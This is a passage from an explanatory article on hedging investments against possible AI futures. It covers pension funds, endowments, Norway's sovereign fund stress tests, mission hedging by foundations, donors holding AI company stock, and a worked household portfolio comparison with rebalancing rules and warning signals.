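| All in 20-year inflation-protected bonds | Assets 61, short by 7 | Assets 133, short by 15 |
| 60 in shares, 30 in the same bonds | Assets 68, roughly balanced | Assets 80, short by 68 |
| All in two-year bonds | Assets 87, surplus of 19 | Assets 94, short by 54 |

The fund in the first row matches its assets to its liabilities by holding bonds that pay out when its pensions fall due. It has 90 percent of what it owes whatever happens to yields, but it needs new contributions to close the gap. Long bonds are the safe choice for this fund, though they can ruin a household that must sell early. A growth shock that raises real yields would help most underfunded pension funds. An AI bust, or a boom in which frightened workers push safe yields down, is a greater danger to them.

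Some funds borrow to buy more bonds, to try to match their promises without selling their shares. If the fund in the second row borrowed 60 to hold extra 20-year bonds, those bonds would lose 19 when yields rose to 5 percent. Lenders would demand 19 in collateral, and the fund's own bonds would be worth only 20. The value of its promises would have fallen by 32, but the fund couldn't use that gain as collateral. Many British pension funds faced such collateral demands in September 2022, when bond yields jumped within days. They sold long bonds to raise cash, which pushed yields higher, until the Bank of England stepped in and bought £19 billion of bonds.

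If anything, American funds moved away from matching in 2026. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* reports that pension funds, endowments and similar owners cut their holdings of long-term Treasuries that year and were the only group of investors that didn't add corporate bonds. BNY gives no percentage for this group and doesn't separate pension funds from endowments. A pension fund that sold long bonds and bought nothing as long in their place would have gained when yields rose later in the year, but it would lose more in a bust.

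Bonds can't match every pension promise. If AI improves medicine so much that people live for 30 years after retiring instead of 20, a fixed yearly pension costs 32 percent more at a real yield of 3 percent. The employer behind the fund may also fail. A software company's pension fund has the same reason to avoid software shares as the company's staff do, because a collapse in those shares could leave it needing more money from an employer that is also in trouble.

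### Endowments and yearly spending

A university endowment of $100 million that pays out 4 percent a year provides $4 million. If a bust cuts its value by 35 percent and it still pays out 4 percent, the payment falls to $2.6 million, but the university still has to pay its staff. With $12 million in short-term bonds, the endowment could pay the full $4 million for three years without selling shares at low prices.

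Rising yields hurt an endowment more than a pension fund, whose liabilities shrink in present value when yields rise. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that since 2022, shares have tended to fall along with bonds when real yields rise. They recommend holding shorter-term bonds, commodities and safe currencies alongside long-term Treasuries. Their evidence for the change covers only four years, which included an unusual burst of inflation.

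Wages are the biggest cost for most universities. If wages kept pace with an AI boom, professors' pay would rise too, and an endowment full of long bonds would fall far behind the university's costs. If wages fell during the boom, families might be unable to pay fees or might see less point in a degree. Shares would help in both cases, so a broad portfolio with a few years' spending in short bonds is a reasonable starting point.

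### What Norway's fund has tested

Norway's sovereign fund, the largest in the world, was worth more than 22,000 billion kroner in August 2026, or over $2 trillion. It pays for a quarter of the national budget, its chief executive said that month (Tangen (2026), in *The Finance Speech*). The government aims to spend no more than 3 percent of the fund a year, which is the fund's assumed return after inflation. Tangen imagined a crash like the one in the 1930s, with shares losing 80 percent. The fund would shrink to under 10,000 billion kroner, and the 3 percent rule would allow about 290 billion of spending a year instead of the 579 billion in the 2026 budget. The difference is about what Norway spends on its armed forces and hospitals together.

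Every year the fund also estimates its losses in several bad scenarios. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* gives these results for the portfolio at the end of 2025.

| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| World splits into rival economic blocs | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Debt crisis in one region | −39% | −15% | −32% |
| Extreme weather and crop failures | −24% | −10% | −20% |

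In the AI correction scenario, spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive. Investors expect lower profits and demand a higher equity premium, while central banks cut interest rates. The fund's analysts estimate that the resulting changes in share and bond prices would lose the fund about 7,400 billion kroner. An analyst quoted by DW, the German broadcaster, put the loss at only about 18 percent. That figure may come from an earlier test, because the fund's analysts made the scenario more severe as AI investment grew.

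Bonds offset some of the losses only in the AI correction. In the other three scenarios, bonds, shares and property all lose value. The analysts add that several scenarios could happen together, for example if a split between economic blocs also ruined the returns on AI investment. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, uses the scenarios in internal exercises and to prepare for emergencies, according to its *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*. *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation*, an article for institutional investors, notes that most large investors discuss such risks without giving a figure.

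Bonds didn't follow the AI scenario's pattern in 2026. In the third quarter, Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost 3.5 percent on bonds and gained 0.5 percent on shares, according to AFP's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026). In the little more than four months to 6 November, the fund lost about 8 percent of its value, mainly because of American shares (Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026)). Bonds are a poor hedge for shares when yields rise because of inflation or government borrowing.

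The published tests leave out a future in which AI succeeds and wages fall. This is understandable because the tests are meant to find large losses, and a fund with 70 percent in shares would probably gain. But the state that owns the fund could still face a budget shortfall. Suppose taxes on pay provide 30 of every 100 kroner in the budget, and they fall by half. The fund, which provides 25, would have to grow by 60 percent to make up the missing 15. Norway is better placed than most countries to cover such a gap because it owns a large share of the world's companies. In an AI bust, however, the fund and tax revenue would fall together while more people claimed unemployment benefits.

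Tangen recalled that an emergency fund Norway set up in 1904 bought British, French and German government bonds, which seemed the safest investments available. The fund had lost much of its value after the First World War, and the government closed it in 1925.

### Why fund managers shrugged off the robot warnings

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies warned that their technology might soon kill people on a large scale. Katie Martin (2026), in a *Financial Times* column on how investors should hedge against a robot disaster, noted that markets barely reacted. South Korea's stock market fell more than 3 percent at the start of the week, but the main American indexes showed no visible effect. Gold was steady, and government bonds, which investors often buy when they are frightened, stayed near their weakest levels in decades.

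Martin offers several explanations. Investors may think the warnings are a strange form of marketing, or that slower spending on AI would be good for the companies' finances. Or they may believe the warnings but see no way to hedge against extinction. A manager who sold shares because of AI risk would probably have to buy government bonds, which face a more familiar threat from budget deficits.

That reasoning holds for extinction, but extinction is only one of the six futures. A pension fund can prepare for a bust that lowers yields, and a government can prepare to collect less from taxes on pay. Managers also have a personal reason to invest as their peers do, because clients rarely fire them for losing money when everyone else does.

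### Mission hedging

Most foundations that dislike an industry either refuse to own its shares or ignore the matter and invest for the best return. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed a third policy, mission hedging. A foundation that fights lung cancer might buy more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. The shares should rise if smoking increases and fall if it declines, so the foundation would have more money when there are more smokers to help and less when there are fewer.

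In Roth Tran's model, a foundation first invests its endowment. A shock then changes both the harmful activity and the returns on its assets, and the foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. If it moves a little of its endowment from asset $k$ to asset $j$, the change in the good it expects to do is

$$E[U_A]\,E[r_j-r_k]+\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\;r_j-r_k)$$

where $r$ is an asset's return and $U_A$ is the good that one more dollar would do. The first term is the gain or loss in average return. The second is positive if asset $j$ tends to beat asset $k$ when a dollar does the most good. A foundation that retrains the unemployed should therefore prefer assets that hold up in recessions, while one that protects open land may want shares that rise during building booms.

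The strategy works only if money does more good when the problem is worse. An advertising campaign that persuades 1 percent of smokers to quit meets this condition, because it helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 150,000 in a country with 15 million. The condition may not hold for a problem that becomes hopeless as it grows.

*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extended the idea to individual donors, governments and careers. Its example is a charity that has $1 million and works on climate change. A diversified portfolio earns the charity $50,000 whatever happens. Oil shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, an average of $35,000 if the two are equally likely. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. The oil shares therefore buy an average of 3,050 healthy years, compared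 with 2,750 for the diversified portfolio, despite earning less on average. They do more good only if each dollar buys more than four times as many healthy years under severe warming as under mild warming.

### A foundation that works on AI risk

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and will spend it in five years. It sees a 25 percent chance that AI advances fast in that time. The last two columns show how much good it expects to do, where one unit is the good that $1 million does if AI advances slowly.

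| Holding | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly | Average | Good done if a dollar counts triple in the fast case | Good done if it counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad portfolio | $150 million | $125 million | $131 million | 206 | 113 |
| AI shares | $300 million | $70 million | $128 million | 278 | 90 |

If a dollar does three times as much good when AI advances fast, holding AI shares lets the foundation do about 35 percent more good, but if a dollar does only half as much, the foundation does 20 percent less. The foundation therefore has to decide whether its money would be more useful in a fast advance or a slow one. In a fast advance, research and warnings might matter more because danger would be closer. But there would be less time to train researchers, and other donors would have far more to give, because many people who fund work on AI safety already own AI shares. For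 the same reason, the field as a whole may already have all the mission hedging it needs. *When to diversify*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that thinking about when money does the most good can lead a donor to diversify.

AI shares may also follow AI progress only loosely. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimates that a simple portfolio of such shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with progress, where 1 is a perfect match. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, barely above the S&P 500's 0.15. Under most of the essay's assumptions, a diversified portfolio did more good. Its data end in April 2022, before AI brought in much revenue, so the link may be stronger now. Still, Nvidia's shares didn't move consistently around the AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

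Concentrating a portfolio in AI shares is costly even if they have the same average return as the market, because volatility slows compounding. If the market compounds at 5 percent a year with volatility of 15 percent, its average yearly return is about 6.1 percent. AI shares with the same average return but volatility of 30 percent compound at only about 1.6 percent. After twenty years, $100 would typically grow to $265 in the market and $138 in AI shares.

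This argument counts strongly against putting everything in AI shares but only weakly against a modest tilt. If the foundation keeps 80 percent in the market and puts 20 percent in AI shares, and the correlation between them is 0.6, its endowment compounds at about 4.8 percent. A small donor in a large field can also care less about volatility, because its own losses hardly change what the whole field can spend.

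Other investors may already have bid up the price of the hedge. At the prices in Chen's model, AI shares return less on average, which would leave the foundation with about a fifth less after ten years. If wealthy optimists set prices instead, the hedge could be cheap.

A foundation must also consider how the holding looks. Critics could suspect that a group calling for stricter AI rules is going easy on companies it owns shares in, or that it would profit if its campaign failed. Roth Tran found that 64 percent of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so most have no donors to lose. The Gates Foundation kept its investment policy after the *Los Angeles Times* attacked it in a 12-article series in 2007. But an AI safety group that depends on its reputation with lawmakers has more to lose.

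Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money and usually barely affects the share price. In one model Roth Tran cites, a polluting firm would clean up only once the investors who avoided it held about 20 percent of all investments in the model. But a new AI company that an investor funds directly might not find the money elsewhere, so Hillebrandt limits the strategy to markets where others would readily take the investor's place.

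Mission hedging suits few institutions. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association in 2019 that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and wouldn't suit universities, whose goals are much broader than any one problem.

### Spending now or later

A foundation that expects advanced AI soon may do better to spend its money than to hedge it. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investments a year, which lets many of them last indefinitely. But a foundation might see a 10 percent chance each year that AI will arrive and make its money useless. If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit (γ = 1), and the foundation otherwise values every year equally, it should spend 10 percent of its remaining money each year. A foundation with $100 million would spend $10 million in the first year and, if its investments returned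 5 percent a year, have about $57 million left after ten years. At a 20 percent yearly chance, it would spend $20 million in the first year and have about $17 million left after ten.

The LessWrong post *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that some donors should give much faster. Written before Anthropic listed its shares, it advised shareholders in leading AI companies to sell and donate most of what they planned to give for AI safety. It estimated that the field's donors were worth tens of billions of dollars but gave only hundreds of millions a year. It expected good projects to have plenty of money once those donors could sell their shares. An early gift can also help a new organization hire people, learn and become able to use larger grants later. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that organizations need years to earn policymakers' trust, so giving too early is a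 smaller mistake than giving too late.

The best reason to wait is that donors learn. One commenter on the first post illustrated this with invented numbers. A donor thinks $1 for a favorite project now is as good as $1.70 for it in a year. But the donor may find a better project by then, so $1.40 in a year that could go to any project would be as good as the $1 now. The donor should then wait only if the money is likely to grow by more than 40 percent in the year. A diversified portfolio is unlikely to grow that fast, though AI shares have in some years. Another commenter doubted that money was the obstacle, since some large funders could already have given ten times as much. If the shortage is of people who can choose good grants, a foundation should hire them before it spends faster.

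### Donors whose wealth is AI stock

Anthropic's listing has made this choice urgent for many people. The company has put 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund, and it gives up to three more shares for each one that employees pledge to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that these gifts were worth $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. At $87.64, the price on 23 November, they were worth $144 billion. Charities as a group therefore gain or lose about $1.6 billion for every dollar the share price rises or falls.

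The seven founders have also pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but can change their minds. They may have to wait up to a year to sell. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

An employee might have $5 million of Anthropic stock and plan to give $3 million of it to AI safety. If the shares soar, thousands of colleagues will be rich too, and many will fund the same causes. A gift would do more good if the shares collapsed, because the field would be short of money, but so would the employee. The employee should therefore sell some shares as soon as the rules allow and keep part of the proceeds in safer assets, even if AI shares have a higher expected return. Waiting makes more sense for a donor who expects to find much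 better projects, or who supports a cause that few other AI shareholders care about.

An American who sells $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing can owe about $238,000 in federal tax. An owner who instead gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charity, avoids that tax, and the fund can sell them and diversify. But the money can then go only to charities and similar approved uses, which exclude political campaigns and most intensive lobbying. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* advises against these funds for donors who may want to influence policy.

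Charities that expect donations from people who hold AI shares are exposed to those shares even if they own none. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund could no longer pay grants it had promised. A charity that hires ten people because of a pledge the donor can revoke could likewise lose the money it needs to pay them. It would be safer to hire based on money already in the bank, ask donors to commit to dollar amounts, and sell any donated shares as soon as they arrive.

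## A household plan tested against six futures

The example household is choosing among three plans for its $200,000:

- **Broad plan:** $190,000 in a worldwide share fund and $10,000 in cash.
- **Mixed plan:** $100,000 in the share fund, $70,000 in 30-year inflation-protected bonds and $30,000 in cash.
- **AI plan:** $150,000 in AI shares, $45,000 in the share fund and $5,000 in cash.

The next table shows what each dollar becomes after ten years, adjusted for inflation. All the numbers are invented, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the sums.

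| Future | Share fund | AI shares | Long bonds | Cash | Household's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | $1.60 | $1.20 | $1.30 | $1.20 | $40,000 a year |
| AI bust | $0.90 | $0.40 | $1.60 | $1.10 | Nothing for two years, then $30,000 |
| Boom, wages holding | $2.50 | $4.00 | $0.90 | $1.40 | Rises to $80,000 |
| Boom, wages falling | $2.50 | $4.00 | $0.90 | $1.40 | $40,000 for nine years, then nothing |
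| Political rupture | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.50 | Halves, and spending with it |
| Human catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None |

In the bust, the household loses its pay just after the crash. Even with unemployment benefits and some spending cuts, it needs $58,000 from savings to get through two years. At that point the share fund is down 40 percent, AI shares are down 75 percent and long bonds are up 40 percent. The household spends its cash first, then sells bonds, then the share fund, then AI shares. In the boom with falling wages, it takes $40,000 from savings in the tenth year.

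### What each plan leaves after ten years

The figures in brackets are the years of spending that the money would cover at $40,000 a year, ignoring further returns.

| Future | Broad plan | Mixed plan | AI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | $316,000 (7.9) | $287,000 (7.2) | $258,000 (6.5) |
| AI bust | $99,000 (2.5) | $170,000 (4.3) | $18,000 (0.5) |
| Boom, wages holding | $489,000 (12.2) | $355,000 (8.9) | $720,000 (18.0) |
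| Boom, wages falling | $449,000 (11.2) | $315,000 (7.9) | $680,000 (17.0) |
| Political rupture | $100,000 (2.5) | $86,000 (2.2) | $55,000 (1.4) |
| Human catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI plan's $18,000 in the bust results mostly from selling at the bottom. The household has to sell AI shares it bought for $104,000 to raise the last $26,000 it needs. Of Dollars and Data warned in early 2025 that a heavy tilt to technology could "prove disastrous" if AGI never arrives, and the outcome in this example is nearly that bad.

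No plan is best in every future, so the choice depends on how likely each future is and how much the household would need the money in it. Suppose that after the ten years its members live another 35 years, and that savings earn 3.5 percent a year after inflation. Every $20,000 saved then supports $1,000 of spending a year. Pay and pension, spread evenly over the same 35 years, add about $26,000 a year in ordinary growth, $22,000 after a bust, $52,000 in the boom where wages hold, $13,000 after a rupture, and nothing in the boom where wages fall.

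The next table shows the guaranteed yearly spending that would be as good as each plan's range of outcomes at γ = 4. It leaves out catastrophe, which affects all three plans equally. The first row uses the mixed odds from the savings calculation. In the other rows, the chance of ordinary growth rises or falls to offset any change in the chance of a bust or a pay collapse.

| Chance of a bust | Chance that pay collapses in a boom | Broad plan | Mixed plan | AI plan |
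|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | **$28,900** | $24,200 | $28,700 |
| 30% | 15% | **$27,500** | $23,800 | $26,500 |
| 15% | 30% | $26,400 | $20,700 | **$28,400** |
| 30% | 0% | $30,600 | **$31,700** | $26,700 |

The mixed plan, which is close to what many advisers would call prudent, does best only if the household is almost certain to keep its pay. With a 30 percent chance of a bust, it does worse than the broad plan once the chance of a pay collapse exceeds about 2 percent. A household that lives entirely on savings after a boom needs a lot of shares, and the mixed plan holds only $100,000 of them.

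Doubling the chance of a pay collapse gives the AI plan the highest score, but that depends on AI shares quadrupling in the same boom. If competition or private ownership limited them to returning $1.50 for each dollar invested, the AI plan's score in the third row would drop from $28,400 to $19,500, the lowest of the three plans. About a 12 percent chance of such weak returns is enough to make the broad plan score highest again, and it would be hard to argue that the chance is lower.

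The scores also depend on risk aversion. At γ = 1, the AI plan beats the broad plan even at the mixed odds, by $36,100 to $35,400. Someone with risk aversion that low can hold more AI shares, but people tend to learn how much losses bother them only after a crash.

### The household's decision

A variant of the broad plan holds $30,000 in cash, $150,000 in the share fund and $20,000 in AI shares. It ends with $16,000 less than the broad plan in ordinary growth, but $2,000 more in the bust and $8,000 more in either boom. Gains on the AI shares in a boom make up for the returns lost by holding more cash, and the variant's score is within $200 of the broad plan's in every row of the table.

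Since the scores don't show which of the two is better, the household can consider what the calculation leaves out. With $30,000 in cash, it could go a year without pay before selling anything, and it would have money to spend if its broker's systems failed. That seems worth more than the $16,000, so this household chooses the variant. A household that is sure of its pay could reasonably leave out the AI shares and add some bonds.

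### A worker paid in AI company stock

Suppose the engineer at an AI company has the same pay and mortgage, with $150,000 in the employer's shares, $45,000 in a share fund and $5,000 in cash. These holdings amount to the AI plan, though the engineer didn't choose it. The AI plan is a valuable hedge only in the boom with falling wages, but AI is likely to raise the engineer's pay in either boom, so the engineer probably doesn't need that hedge.

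If the two booms are combined into a 25 percent chance of higher pay and the other odds stay the same, keeping the stock scores $29,700, selling it to copy the broad plan scores $33,700, and the mixed plan scores $33,900. The engineer's best hedge is to sell most of the stock. The gain is probably larger, because a single company is riskier than AI shares as a group. A commenter in *We need a standard set of community advice* went further, suggesting that people whose careers and hopes already depend on AGI should perhaps invest against it.

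When American employers pay staff in shares, the shares usually count as ordinary income on the day the worker receives them, so a worker who sells at once owes little extra tax. Selling older shares that have risen a lot may bring a large tax bill, which can justify spreading the sales over several years but rarely justifies never selling. Many employers restrict when staff may trade and forbid them to buy options that gain value when the company's shares fall.

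If an engineer expects AI to take over AI engineering as well, the mixed odds apply again, and the broad plan and the AI plan score almost the same. Even then, a basket of AI shares would be safer than shares in one employer.

### The order in which to act

1. **Build the reserve.** A household with expensive debts can stop at a month's spending, clear the debts and then finish the reserve. Without any cash, the next car repair goes straight back on the credit card.
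2. **Pay off costly debt.** A card that charges 20 percent costs $1,000 a year on a $5,000 balance. Paying it off earns that 20 percent for certain, in every future where the lender can still collect. The household's 5 percent mortgage doesn't count as costly, since Treasury bonds pay about as much. An employer's 50 percent match on retirement savings beats even the credit card, so it is worth taking first if the budget allows.
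3. **Buy broad holdings.** This money does most of the hedging, and the household should finish this step before it thinks about which companies will win.
4. **Add a tilt, if any, with a written maximum.** The example household might write: "No more than $20,000 of our savings will ever go into AI shares, and we will not add to them after a fall."

Capping the money put into the hedge limits the loss but lets the hedge grow. If AI shares triple and nothing else moves, the $20,000 becomes $60,000, or a quarter of the household's $240,000, which exposes the household to a large loss in a bust. A second limit, on the percentage of the portfolio held in AI shares, reduces that exposure. At 15 percent, the household would sell $24,000 of AI shares and keep $36,000. But it would be selling part of its protection during the boom it was meant for, so the second limit should be looser than the first.

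### Fixed rules or case-by-case changes

Rebalancing means selling what has grown and buying what has lagged, to return to the chosen proportions. Without it, a portfolio with 60 percent in shares at the end of 1989 would have had 80 percent in shares by the end of 2021, according to *Rational rebalancing* (Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2022). In the worst calendar year between 1926 and 2021, a portfolio with 60 percent in shares lost 26.6 percent, and one with 80 percent in shares lost 34.9 percent.

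The researchers, who work for the fund company Vanguard, simulated many possible paths for share and bond prices, with trading costs that rise when markets are volatile. Rebalancing once a year did best for most portfolios. Its advantage over monthly rebalancing was worth 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year to investors, and 1.52 points in the most volatile fifth of the simulations. Frequent traders paid more in a turbulent market and often had to reverse trades they had just made. The simulations compare rules only with one another, so they don't show whether a rule beats an investor's judgment.

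Fund investors' returns offer evidence of how well people judge when to buy and sell. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) estimates that the average dollar in American funds earned 8.7 percent a year over the decade to 2025, while the funds themselves returned 9.9 percent, because of when people put money in and took it out. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for American share funds and 1.2 points for single-sector funds, which an AI tilt would resemble. For the decade to 2022, the gap for sector funds was 4.4 points.

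But the gap is a poor measure of bad decisions. Suppose a fund gains 50 percent one year and nothing the next. Its record shows about 22 percent a year, yet somebody who bought after the first year earned nothing. That buyer lost no money by buying late and may not have had the money to invest sooner. Riley (2026) points out in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* that even if all returns were random, people who chased past winners would show a large gap without being any poorer for it. Using Morningstar's sample for the decade to 2024, Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds’ Returns* that poor timing cost investors only 0.10 percentage points a year. Riley, a co-author of that paper, adds that some individuals may still lose much more.

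Professionals don't always keep to their targets either. Benefits Canada's *Are Pension Funds Bad at Rebalancing?* describes a study covering twenty years, which found that pension funds rebalanced considerably less after a good year for shares. Norway's sovereign fund, by contrast, follows written rules. *The History of Rebalancing of the Fund*, by the fund's manager, NBIM, found that these rules had brought lower risk and higher returns than letting the mix drift. That is one fund's history, and NBIM notes elsewhere that returning to fixed proportions is no longer the best policy if returns are partly predictable.

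Rebalancing by rule can also lose money. In CFA Institute's *Rebalancing's Hidden Cost* (2025), the finance professor Campbell Harvey estimates that large funds lose about 0.08 percent a year, or $160 on $200,000, to traders who anticipate their rebalancing. A household avoids this cost because nobody will bother to anticipate its trades. Harvey also warns that rebalancing can deepen losses, because it means buying more of whatever is falling.

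In a long boom, rebalancing sells the best performers every year. The household's chosen plan would reach about $482,000 in a steady ten-year boom if rebalanced annually, compared with $497,000 if left alone. The $15,000 difference is small when wealth has more than doubled, and rebalancing keeps the portfolio from becoming much riskier. A yearly rule holds risk at the level the household chose without requiring anyone to stay calm in a crash. That is a better reason to adopt one than the evidence that investors lose money by using their own discretion, which is weaker than fund companies suggest.

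### Signals for revising the plan

A yearly review can also take in news about which future is arriving. Four signals are worth following, though all of them can mislead.

**Long real yields** should rise if investors start to expect a growth shock. The 30-year real yield averaged 2.58 percent in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and was 3.31 percent on 3 December 2026. But much of that rise had other causes. In October, about 80 percent of a panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, told the Clark Center Forum that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to higher yields.

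Looking only at inflation-protected bonds doesn't rule out these other causes. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the 2026 rise in 10-year yields was in real yields. The signal can also fail in the other direction, since frightened workers could hold yields down by saving more during a boom that ruins them.

**The labor share** should fall if AI moves income from workers to owners, but its level depends heavily on how it is defined. The official figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8 percent. For the same quarter, DiSalvo and York (2026), in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, calculate that workers received 50.4 percent of gross domestic income, but 68.3 percent after subtracting taxes on business and the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. This second share was about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s, so today's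 figure is low but close to that of the late 1940s.

A higher tariff can lower the official labor share even if nobody's pay changes, and the business cycle moves it too. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the recent fall looks much like those in earlier recoveries. A new low in one quarter is therefore no reason to buy AI shares. Several years of decline, along with falling real pay, would be a much better reason.

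**Demand for one's own occupation** matters most to the household, because pay in that occupation can collapse even when national figures are good. A translator can track the rates clients offer, the number of enquiries and how long colleagues take to find work. An economist at ING told Scheid that AI has let many firms delay or reduce hiring, so new recruits may be affected before existing staff. But hiring also slows when interest rates rise or customers stop spending. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reported in February that job openings had become scarce across the economy, so translation software might not be the cause of a drop in advertisements for translators.

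A household can also respond to this signal by hedging its labor. Of Dollars and Data suggests learning skills that AI can't easily replace, such as caring for people, though its author expects some of these guesses to be wrong. If a $5,000 course had a one-in-four chance of saving $10,000 a year in pay for ten years, it would be worth $25,000 on average, far more than most portfolio tilts of that size.

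**Rules on moving capital**, such as limits on withdrawals or foreign accounts, could be a sign that ownership is becoming less secure. The most serious ones often arrive without notice. In 2015, Greece announced on a Sunday that its banks would be closed the next day. But many proposed restrictions never become law, and others affect only investors from a hostile country. Moving savings at every proposal would mean paying a lot in fees and tax, so a household that wants a foreign account is better off opening it in quiet times.

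The household can limit the damage from a false signal by deciding in advance when to respond and by how much. It might move money only if the signal from its own occupation and at least one other signal agree at two yearly reviews, and then move no more than $10,000. This rule would be too slow for a sudden crisis, which the reserve is meant to cover.

### Signs that a plan has become a bet

- The owner has raised the written maximum after a good year, or bought more after a fall to bring down the average price paid.
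- The reserve has shrunk because the money "could be working harder" in AI shares.
- The plan needs AI to reach some level by a particular date.
- The owner has borrowed, or bought funds that borrow. Ptak found that investors in funds that multiply the daily moves of a single share earned less than the share itself over the three years to 2024.
- The owner can explain why other investors are wrong, but not which bills the holding is meant to pay.
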